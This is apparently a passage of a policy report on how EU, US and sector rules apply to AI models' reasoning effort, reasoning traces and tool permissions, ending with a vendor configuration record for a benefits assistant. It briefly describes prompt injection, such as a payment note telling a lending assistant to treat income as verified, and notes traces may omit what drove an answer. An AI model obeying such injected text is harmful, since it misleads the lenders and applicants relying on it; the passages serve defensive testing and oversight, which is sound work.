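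The European Commission can still designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Test results also count, and they vary with reasoning effort. The Commission can also change the threshold or add others. But designation is aimed at models with wide effects across the EU, so one agency's letter tool would not plausibly prompt it.

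### What developers have to document

The EU AI Act requires developers to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits. At a minimum, developers must describe the model's intended tasks, how it interacts with outside software, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means of building it into a product. Tool calling is a form of interaction with outside software. Reasoning effort arguably belongs under technical means, but the Act's list does not name it.

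The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns these items into a model documentation form. Signatories should normally send an integrator the parts meant for it within 14 days of a request. The form's closest item to reasoning effort is a benchmarked amount of computation used while the model answers, but this item concerns energy use and goes to the EU's AI Office on request rather than to integrators. A developer could complete the form without giving accuracy at each effort level or mentioning that a new version has a lower default effort level.

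The Code's safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires signatories to update a model's risk report if a change materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risks. Examples of such changes include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, so adding a higher maximum effort level could require an update. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

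This is the clearest reference to both settings in the EU documents, but it concerns the developer's decisions about the model. By the time the integrator picks between existing effort levels, the developer should already have considered both settings. The risk report goes to the AI Office, and the agency may see only a published summary, or nothing.

The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for these risks internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Someone at the developer should therefore own the risk of a new effort level. The Code does not require an equivalent role at the integrator.

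### Duties for the finished assistant

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The assistant fits that description even though a caseworker approves its recommendations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the draft also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the assistant into smaller agents would not help the integrator avoid the classification.

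The EU AI Act has an exemption for systems that only perform preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. A tool that finds pages in a policy manual might qualify, but one that recommends ending a household's benefits almost certainly would not.

Under the Act, the integrator is the provider of the system and the agency is its deployer. Three of the duties that begin in December 2027 affect the settings without mentioning them.

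The best argument in the Act for disclosing effort is its requirement that the instructions for use give the accuracy the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. If the instructions allowed the agency to choose low effort but gave only the assistant's 2% error rate at high effort, they would omit a circumstance the integrator could easily have foreseen.

The system must also record events automatically, including events relevant to identifying a risk or a substantial modification. A change in the effort value or in a tool permission should count as such an event. The Act does not require these records to include reasoning traces. The integrator and the agency must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is slightly longer than 180 days.

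Finally, the integrator has to design the assistant so that people can oversee it, and the agency has to assign competent staff with the authority to do so. The staff must be able to recognise when they are relying on the assistant too heavily, and to override it. This oversight duty supports an approval step for payments but leaves the integrator to decide how the step works.

### Is a new setting a substantial modification?

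A substantial modification is a change, made after the system goes on sale, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that the system meets those requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new one. For benefits systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, so the integrator that doubled the error rate would also assess the result.

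The closest published example to a change in reasoning effort is in Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In the example, a personnel department uses the vendor's configuration screen to change how a system scores job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr does not settle whether it is a substantial modification and asks the EU's AI Office for guidance. The paper lists external tools, system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance.

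Applied to the assistant, the definition gives these results.

| Change | The first assessment covered it | The first assessment did not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort raised from medium to high | Not substantial | Probably not substantial, unless tests show a new problem |
| Effort lowered from high to low | Not substantial | Substantial if accuracy falls below the declared level |
| Payment tool added, with a caseworker's approval | Not substantial | Probably substantial |
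| Approval step removed from the payment tool | Not substantial, but hard to justify in the assessment | Almost certainly substantial |

Raising effort is the most awkward case because the definition depends on whether compliance is "affected", which could literally include an improvement. Under the EU guidance on product rules, from which the Act borrows the idea, the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. On that narrower reading, an increase in effort that only reduced errors would not count. But higher effort can also cause delay, needless refusals and more personal data in traces, so the integrator would need test results before relying on that reading.

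A payment tool is easier to judge because it affects both cybersecurity and human oversight. A prompt injection could now affect a household's income, which makes the caseworker's approval much more important. It is less certain whether the tool also changes the assistant's purpose. The Act lists assessing eligibility and reducing benefits under the same heading, and Schnurr finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. Even if the purpose stayed the same, the integrator would need a new assessment if the tool affected compliance.

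Schnurr points out that providers can choose how much the first assessment covers. An integrator could avoid later assessments by including every effort level and a future payment tool in the first one. Just listing them should not be enough, because the assessment has to show that the planned versions comply. For effort, that would mean including accuracy results at the lowest and highest levels.

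Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that firms are not discouraged from improving their products. The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, companies that would benefit from that approach. But Schnurr also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Such a check would catch an integrator that lowered reasoning effort by one level every few months.

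None of this gives the agency any rights today. An assistant sold in December 2026 has no conformity assessment under these rules, so the agency has no such assessment to compare a later version against. Until such assessments exist, the agency needs a contract that says which changes require a new test.

### Who carries the provider's duties?

An integrator that adds the payment tool remains the provider and has to repeat the assessment. If the agency's own engineers connect the assistant to the payment system, and the change is substantial, the agency becomes the provider. It then has to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and carry out the assessment. A benefits office may not have the staff for this work.

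The integrator would no longer be the provider of that modified system, but it would have to help. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Nobody's role changes if a caseworker picks an effort level from a menu that the integrator assessed. If the caseworker finds a way to select an untested level, the agency may breach its duty to follow the instructions, and it could in principle become a provider if the effect were serious enough.

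An agency can also become a provider by giving a general tool a high-risk purpose, such as by building a benefits agent with ChatGPT's workspace agents. Data Protection Report lists building an agent of this kind as one way for a buyer to become a provider. The tool's original provider can avoid the duty to help the agency if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system, so the agency should check the terms of use before anyone builds the agent.

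Sometimes the model's developer makes the change, for example by releasing a new version with a lower default effort. The integrator remains the provider of the assistant. The Omnibus requires the integrator and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the integrator needs, and makes breaches subject to fines. The integrator should use that agreement to require notice of new defaults. The agency could then use the EU's voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers to obtain the same notice from the integrator.

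### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

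A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law limits these to events, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Wrongly stopping households' benefits does not meet that definition, however many households are affected.

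SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement. The report does not have to cover the default effort, the effort used in tests, access to traces or tool permissions, though a developer may cover them in a system card.

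The framework must explain how the developer decides when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. Because each developer sets its own criteria, one could count a higher maximum reasoning effort as a substantial modification while another does not. A large developer that breaks its published criteria faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Buyers can read the criteria, but only California's attorney general can enforce the penalty.

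New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering settings. It required a testing procedure to assess whether a model could be run with more computing resources, or combined with other software, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Longer reasoning fits the first description, and added tools fit the second.

Amendments in March 2026 replaced that protocol with a framework modelled on California's, which has no such item in its list. The amended act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither deadline would apply to an integrator that lowered the assistant's effort setting without disclosing it.

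### Do training-compute thresholds miss longer reasoning and tools?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that thresholds based on training become less useful when developers can buy capability by letting a model compute for longer. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model released in January 2025, illustrates the point. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) for each token. A common estimate of training compute is

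6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

This is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. The later training that taught the model to reason added comparatively little, and customers' use of reasoning or tools, however heavy, would not bring the model closer to either threshold.

Defenders of the thresholds see them as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a regulator can measure training compute before release, then use other evidence to decide which models need stricter treatment. Other rules can cover what the filter misses, by regulating how a system is used or by requiring an assessment of the whole system with its tools.

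The EU's text supports this reply in the case of the benefits assistant. The high-risk rules apply to any model, whether its training used 10²² operations or 10²⁶, and the requirements on accuracy, cybersecurity and oversight apply to the system as sold. But these rules are at least a year away and cover only listed uses, so a general programming agent that became dangerous at high reasoning effort might fall outside them.

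The reply is weaker for assessments of models with systemic risk, because the Code of Practice tells developers to consider tools and inference compute only once a model is already in that stricter category. The EU can close the gap by designating a model below the threshold, but this is not automatic. The model must be found to match the most capable models, and the Commission may need months of evidence to designate it.

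The objection largely holds for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither law lists high-risk uses or lets a regulator designate a smaller model because of its tools or its results at high reasoning effort. Both cover the largest developers' latest models, which are the most likely source of catastrophic risk. But an integrator that combined a smaller open-weight model with long reasoning and a payment tool would have no obligations under either law.

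Adding inference compute to the threshold would not fix this. Suppose the assistant's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. At 12,000 reasoning tokens a case and 250,000 cases a year, its reasoning would use

(2 × 10¹¹) × 12,000 × 250,000 = 6 × 10²⁰

operations, or 0.006% of the EU's threshold. A popular chatbot at its lowest setting could use far more in total while reasoning very little about any one question. A better trigger would be the model's results on dangerous or sensitive tasks, tested at the highest effort and with the widest set of tools that customers can select.

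## Rules for health care, finance and defence

Hospitals, banks and armed forces had their own rules for buying risky software long before reasoning models existed. Those rules differ most in who has to approve a change. A maker of medical software may need a federal regulator's permission to lower reasoning effort. A US bank can usually decide for itself whether to give its credit assistant a new data source, and the main US guidance on banks' models has excluded generative AI since April 2026. In defence, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI, but the strictest limits on reasoning traces come from much older rules on classified information.

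### Health care: a hospital lowers effort

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI assistant that reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. Someone lowers the assistant's reasoning effort setting from high to low to save money. The consequences depend first on whether the assistant is legally a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four conditions. One is that the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support health professionals and let them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

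FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance from January, explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI. The agency also issued it without the usual public comments. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. But JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight. Emergency triage is time-critical almost by definition, so the assistant is probably a device, although the same model probably isn't one when it is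 used to draft discharge letters.

A vendor seeking the exemption might offer a nurse the trace summary to review as the basis for the answer. This would be a poor choice because a trace can leave out what led to the answer. A nurse can check the patient's pulse, the recorded symptoms and the triage rule much more reliably.

If the assistant is a device, its manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid a submission for every update, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes these plans in detail, and FDA's current edition (2025), issued in August 2025, keeps their three parts. A plan for the triage assistant could work like this:

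- The description of modifications says that effort may move between high and low on a named model version.
- The modification protocol sets the tests and the pass mark in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs missed emergencies against shorter waits.

Such a plan suits effort settings well because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the pass mark before anyone has a reason to relax it. But much of the 2024 text concerns retraining, which lowering effort doesn't involve, so the plan would have to rely mostly on performance tests.

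Those tests could be large. Suppose the department receives 300 patients a day, 60 of them urgent, and the assistant misses 1% of urgent cases at high effort and 2% at low. At low effort, it would miss about 219 more urgent patients a year. To detect that difference with the same error rates as in the benefits agency's test, the manufacturer would need about 2,310 urgent cases at each setting. The department sees that many in 39 days. Low effort might also help some patients by giving the nurse an answer sooner, so the manufacturer would have to measure response time as well.

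If the plan covers the change and the tests succeed, the manufacturer can lower the default and record the change in its quality system. If the tests fail and the manufacturer lowers the default anyway, it has deviated from the plan. According to the FDA, a deviation would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency could seek a seizure or an injunction. If the plan does not cover effort, the manufacturer has to decide whether the change is significant enough for a new submission. The guidance on plans is voluntary, but manufacturers must submit significant changes and document smaller ones. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August edition also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

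The FDA wrote this guidance for manufacturers, so a hospital that lowers the model's reasoning effort itself is in a different position. It is using the device as sold if the authorised instructions offer the low setting. If the manufacturer put that setting in the menu without testing it, the manufacturer has marketed a configuration without evidence that it is safe.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers say in the labelling that a device has a plan. When they make changes, they should describe them, give the device's current performance and explain how users will hear about updates. Public summaries should list the planned modifications and the performance required for each, though manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. A hospital could therefore learn about a lower default reasoning setting before it caused harm.

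Stored traces may also fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which protects identifiable patient information held by hospitals and the contractors that handle it for them. A trace that repeats a patient's symptoms next to a record number clearly contains such information. The integrator, the cloud host and the developer may all need contracts that limit what they do with it. In 2016 the US health department took the position that HIPAA covers a cloud company storing encrypted patient data for a hospital, even if the company has no key. An integrator holding encrypted traces that it cannot read would be in much the same position.

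State law usually decides how long a hospital keeps medical records, since HIPAA's privacy rule sets no period. The rule does give patients a right to copies of records the hospital uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. If a nurse relies on a trace summary when sending a patient home, the summary arguably belongs among those records. The hospital should decide whether it does before storing any summaries, because a patient might ask for one that engineers had kept only for debugging.

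### Finance: a bank adds a data source

A bank's lending assistant reads loan applications and drafts recommendations. The bank now connects it to applicants' account transactions to get a better picture of their income. A year of card payments can also reveal visits to a clinic or gifts to a church. Outsiders can also write some of the text the assistant reads, since anyone could send an applicant one dollar and write in the payment note that the assistant should treat the income as verified.

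The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. Its principles would suit the lending assistant quite well. Under them, banks should generally validate a model before first use, compare its output with real outcomes and consider more analysis before extending it to a new use. They should also validate a vendor's product even if the vendor withholds the code. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the text does not mention reasoning effort, reasoning traces or tool access.

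The guidance would not bind the bank even if it did cover the assistant. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. The bulletin also announced a planned request for information that would cover generative and agentic AI.

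Although the guidance excludes the assistant, the bank's validators would have good reason to test the assistant's output if the bank uses it in a conventional credit score. For example, the assistant might estimate an applicant's income from the transactions and pass the figure to the score. The guidance covers the score, and sound testing of the score includes the quality of its inputs.

On 4 November 2026, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of AI. In the framework, OCC (2026) describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. The framework ranks risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

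Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards. Most of the framework's advice is phrased as what a bank "may" do. After a material change, for example, the bank may document which data and systems the assistant can reach, what actions it can take and when a person should review them. The bank may also reassess the risk, considering how sensitive the data is and whether a mistake could be reversed. The framework also advises reviewing privacy again whenever the data, model or provider changes.

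This advice fits the new data source well. The framework also suggests treating an agent's tool access as part of the attack surface (the places where an attacker can get in), so the bank should test for hostile payment notes. If the bank lowered reasoning effort instead, it would first have to decide that the change was material. The framework's data governance advice also covers new data in prompts, outputs and logs, so an examiner could reasonably ask how long the bank keeps trace summaries and who reads them.

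Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Lending law binds the bank whatever software it uses. Under the federal Regulation B, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. If the transactions counted against the applicant, the bank has to know that and be able to say so. A trace summary is weak evidence of whether they did, for the same reason as in a benefits appeal. The lender must also keep consumer applications, and the recorded information it used to evaluate them, for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. That could include a trace summary that a loan officer relied on, so the bank would need its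 own copy.

Banks in the EU face a stricter rule on changes. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess and approve changes to their technology systems. Connecting the transaction data would count as a change. Lowering the effort setting probably would too, because the rule applies without proof that a change caused harm.

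DORA also regulates contracts with technology suppliers. A contract must describe the service and specify where the supplier processes data and whether it may subcontract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set performance targets and give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet those targets. A bank could use these terms to set a range for the model's reasoning effort and a maximum error rate. A small lender may struggle to get a large developer to agree, but EU supervisors can oversee critical suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, included the European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

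Singapore's central bank has proposed one set of guidelines for conventional models, generative AI and agents. Its November 2025 consultation draft would have financial firms keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Firms would also have to manage changes throughout a system's life, so a lender that adds a new data source to a system should review that system's rating. The central bank's guidelines are not law, but it can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm. A bank should check the draft's status before using its wording in a contract.

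### Defence: an analyst tool starts keeping summaries

Suppose a tool answers intelligence analysts' questions from reports on a classified network. Supervisors want to catch more of its mistakes, so the integrator turns on trace summaries and stores them for 180 days. Storing them would mainly raise a privacy question in the benefits office, but here the summaries may contain secrets that do not appear in the tool's answers.

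The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to develop several new policies for AI.

| Section of the act | What the Pentagon must produce | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide AI security policy and a report to Congress on its effectiveness | Report due by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework for the AI it acquires, followed by contract and certification rules | The rules follow once the framework exists |
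| 1533 | A team to assess AI models, then a framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements | Team due by June 2026; framework by June 2027 |

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains how section 1513 will apply to suppliers. The Pentagon must write the framework into its acquisition regulation and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks contractors' security. The rules would then cover firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, which could include the integrator, the cloud host and the model's developer. Until then, section 1513 binds the Pentagon but not its suppliers. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the Pentagon must weigh the costs of its security requirements against their benefits.

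Section 1512 may matter more for settings that change while a system is in use. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* lists what the report to Congress must cover, including gaps in current practice and commercial products that secure AI while it runs. Such a product could compare the live effort value and tool permissions with the approved ones. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the dates for section 1533 and describes a ban in section 1532 on DeepSeek and on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. More rules may follow, since LawAI, a research institute, reports that drafts of the 2027 act also include provisions on AI procurement.

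CMMC assessments already cover how defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon's standard cyber clause requires contractors to report incidents within 72 hours. But the rules on classified information matter more for the analyst tool.

Under those rules, text that paraphrases a secret report is also secret. Facts that are unclassified on their own can become classified when someone combines them, and a reasoning trace may consist largely of such combinations. One report might list a ship's fuel purchases and another its crew's leave dates. If an analyst asks about fuel prices, the answer might give only a price, while the trace includes a sailing date inferred from the two reports.

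People normally decide how to mark a classified document, but they could not keep up with the tool's summaries. If 50 analysts each ask 40 questions a day for 250 days, the tool produces 500,000 summaries a year. At two minutes each, marking them would take about 16,700 hours, roughly the work of eight full-time employees. Treating the whole store as having the highest classification on the network would be more practical, but an auditor with a lower clearance could not read any of it, including the harmless summaries.

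Turning on summaries can also add software that needs a security review. If a second model writes them, as at Anthropic, that model would read the classified traces and have to run inside the same network. The official who authorised the system should approve both the summary model and the new store before the integrator turns them on. If a debugging tool copied even one classified summary to an ordinary commercial server, the organisation would have to report the spill, contain it and possibly wipe the server. A developer's ordinary commercial encryption would not by itself make the text unclassified.

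The agency could avoid these problems by keeping no reasoning traces, but monitors that cannot read traces generally catch less. A monitor inside the classified network could instead read each trace and then delete it, keeping only its alerts and the action log. Supervisors would have less to review after a mistake, but the agency would store far fewer secrets.

### How the sectors compare

| | Health care | Finance | Defence |
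|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a change | The FDA, for a significant change to a device outside an authorised plan | The bank itself; DORA makes this compulsory in the EU | The official who authorised the system, for changes that affect its security |
| Validation of the exact configuration | The manufacturer tests planned changes to a device against a pass mark the FDA has reviewed | DORA requires tests of changes; US model guidance excludes generative AI, and the OCC framework is advisory | Security review now; a framework for assessing models due by June 2027 |
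| Retention of records | The manufacturer documents changes; state law usually sets periods for medical records | 25 months for US consumer credit applications | Federal records rules set periods; classification limits storage and access |
| Supplier disclosure | Recommended labelling and public summaries describe changes | DORA contracts include audit rights and notice of material developments | Contractors report cyber incidents; section 1513 will lead to further security duties |

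Health care has the strongest check on reasoning effort, because an outside regulator can review the test and the pass mark before the setting changes. But this check applies only to software that counts as a medical device. If a hospital used the same model at the same effort level for triage and discharge letters, the FDA might review only the triage product.

DORA covers more kinds of change because it requires a bank to control changes to its systems whether or not the software makes credit decisions. Its weakness is that the bank approves its own changes, so a bank that tested only security could make the same mistake as the benefits agency's change board.

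The sectors also have conflicting needs for handling traces. A US lender may have to keep a summary for 25 months, a hospital may have to give the patient a copy, and a defence agency may want to delete it within minutes. An integrator that sells the same assistant to all three therefore can't use one default for trace storage, even with the same model and reasoning effort.

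## What buyers should require vendors to disclose

Buyers that need different rules for storing traces can each write their own into a configuration record, attach the record to the contract and hold the vendor to it. The integrator can fill in most of the record because it chooses most of the settings.

TAIRC advises the agency to first document the exact task, the people affected, the decisions that officials must keep, and the uses it forbids. Otherwise the agency may judge a capable product before deciding what it needs the product to do. For the benefits office, a few lines are enough to state that the assistant recommends whether a household still qualifies, that a caseworker decides, and that nobody may use the assistant to pick households for fraud investigations.

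### The fields and the reasons for them

Every buyer needs some of the information below. The rest is worth the expense only for high-risk uses, meaning those in which a mistake can make someone lose money, medical treatment or a legal right. These include advising on benefits but not tidying up meeting notes.

| Field | Every buyer needs | High-risk uses also need | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and host | The dated model release, the host, and any router with the models it may pick | Every firm between the buyer and the model; the model's retirement date | A test result applies only to the version and host that produced it |
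| Effort range | The default | A minimum and maximum for each task | Effort affects accuracy, delay and cost, and defaults change between versions |
| Choice of effort | Whether users, the integrator's software or a router sets it | A log of the value sent with each request | A range is no protection if someone can leave it unnoticed |
| Traces | What reasoning text the vendor keeps, who can read it and for how long | Storage that outlasts the appeal deadline; a count of missing summaries | Traces can hold personal data, and the developer's copy may not last |
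| Tools | Each tool, the data it reaches, and whether it can write or send | The account it uses, the approval step, and caps on amounts and numbers | Tools determine how far a mistake or a hijacking can spread |
| Instructions and safeguards | The safeguards in use and the version of the system prompt | Access to the prompt's full text for a named reviewer | One added instruction can change safety results sharply |
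| Test results | The vendor's results, with the settings behind them | Results on the buyer's own cases at each end of the effort range | Scores from another configuration may not carry over |
| Changes | Who may change each field, and with what notice | A new test before a major change takes effect | Most settings can change without a new product name |

Developers redefine their effort levels, so the integrator should also record the average number of reasoning tokens per case in the accepted tests. The record can identify the system prompt by a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the text. Any edit to the prompt changes the code, and recovering a long prompt from its code is impractical. The fingerprint shows that the integrator edited the prompt but not whether the edit did harm, so a high-risk buyer also needs a reviewer who can read the prompt.

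### The benefits assistant's record

The completed record might look like this. The model name and test figures are invented.

| Field | Accepted entry | Who may change it | Notice and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and host | Model M, release of 15 September 2026, on one named cloud host; no router | The integrator, with the agency's approval | 30 days; full test |
| Effort for eligibility questions | Default high, minimum medium, maximum high; about 12,000 reasoning tokens per case at high | The integrator, with the agency's approval | 30 days; full test |
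| Effort for policy-manual lookups | Low only | The integrator, with the agency's approval | 10 working days; short test |
| Choice of effort | The integrator's software chooses by type of question, and drops from high to medium when more than 50 cases are waiting; caseworkers have no menu | Two named engineers at the integrator, with the agency's approval | 10 working days; short test |
| Traces | Summaries on the agency's servers for 180 days, or until an appeal ends; only investigators can read them | The agency's records officer | 10 working days; check of privacy rules and appeal deadlines |
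| Reading tools | The open case file, the policy manual, and wage records of people in that file | The agency's security officer | 30 days; full test |
| Writing tools | Draft notes in the case record; letters after a caseworker approves the exact text; no payment tool | The agency's security officer | 30 days; full test |
| Instructions and safeguards | Prompt version 12 and its fingerprint; injection filter on; alert after three refused requests | The integrator may fix a security flaw at once; other changes need approval | Fixes: report within one working day, then short test. Other changes: 30 days; full test |
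| Test results | High: 21 wrong recommendations in 1,140 cases. Medium: 28 in 1,140. Low: right page in 198 of 200 lookups | The agency's test team | New entry after every test |

The agency needs separate acceptance tests for the model's behaviour and the software around it. The model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the agency limits how often it may fail. It runs 1,140 cases withheld from the integrator and allows at most 34 wrong recommendations, or 3%, at each effort level. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% would fail about one test in 100, and one with a true rate of 4% would pass about four in 100. The agency also allows at most 11 needless refusals and wants 95% of answers within a minute.

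The software controls must work every time. Testers try to open a second household's file, send a letter without approval, alter a letter after approval, and read a trace summary from a caseworker's account. If any attempt succeeds, the agency rejects the assistant until the integrator fixes the fault. The testers also compare the action log with their own notes, since a log with gaps would be of little use in an appeal.

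After acceptance, the rule for retesting is:

- A full test comes before any change of model or host, any new default or range for eligibility questions, any new or wider tool, and the removal of an approval step or safeguard.
- A short test of 50 cases follows smaller changes. After the fifth small change since the last full test, the agency runs a full one, so that an integrator cannot lower quality in small steps.
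- A shift of more than a quarter in average reasoning tokens on identical cases counts as an unannounced change and leads to a full test.

If the assistant fails, the integrator restores the last accepted configuration. If the developer has withdrawn the model it uses, caseworkers handle eligibility questions themselves until a replacement passes.

The 30-day notice period is based on how long the agency needs for testing. A full test at both effort levels produces 2,280 answers. Software can compare these with the settled outcomes, so staff need to read only the mismatches and a tenth of the matches. Based on the results above, they would read 272 answers, which would take about 45 hours at ten minutes each, so 30 days leaves time for a second attempt. A buyer that runs no tests gains little from such long notice and might do better to negotiate the right to cancel.

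### What existing templates ask for

Public buyers can start from existing documents. TAIRC's evidence package, which introduced the idea of a dated configuration record, is the closest to the record above. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, has published questions for buyers in *Solicitation tips for AI* and criteria for comparing bids in *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) and the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency provide contract wording. The template builds on model AI clauses that the Australian government issued in 2025.

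| Field | TAIRC | Open Contracting Partnership | European Commission | Digital Transformation Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and host | Yes, with intermediaries | Version control; data location | Version, hardware and outside components | Approved model, its owner and data location |
| Effort | Only as part of the "agency configuration" | Only as part of "model configurations" | Arguably, under "relevance of the different parameters" | Arguably, under parameter tuning |
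| Traces | General terms on retention | General questions on logging and retention | Logs and explanations | Logs and explanations |
| Tools and permissions | Tools and data connectors | Integration with other systems | Interaction with other software | Integration with other systems |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, in annexes the buyer completes | Yes, including a stop control |
| Test results | Version, date, method and adverse results | Pilots and real-world data | Dated, signed test reports | Acceptance tests; optional reports |
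| Changes | A definition of material change | Openness about changes; rollback | New documents after a substantial modification | 90 days' notice and new acceptance tests; optional rollback |

None of the four documents mentions reasoning effort or reasoning traces in its AI provisions, and none has a field for each tool's permissions and approvals. General wording could cover these settings, but a buyer would have to think to ask about them.

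Australia's template has the best wording on effort. Sellers must give 90 days' notice of "Continuous Modifications", which include "tuning of AI Model or AI System parameters", and must explain any effect on performance. The change must then pass the original acceptance tests. Lowering effort to save money would probably count as tuning a parameter, so an agency whose integrator did this would be entitled to notice and a test before any harm occurred, which is more than the GSA clause provides.

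The 90-day notice period can be impossible to meet. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire, so an integrator using that model could not have complied. The notice period also applies to corrections of errors, even though a separate clause requires the seller to fix reported faults within a set number of business days. A buyer using the template should add that the integrator may pass on a developer's shorter notice within two working days, and may install urgent security fixes before reporting them.

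Under the EU clauses, a substantial modification includes an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses' own requirements, and one annex lets the buyer set the required accuracy. If the agency writes "no more than 3% wrong recommendations at any permitted effort level", an unplanned cut in effort that pushes errors above this limit becomes a substantial modification under the contract. The supplier must then provide a new conformity assessment and new documents, and the agency may carry out an audit. The agency would have these rights now, before the AI Act's high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

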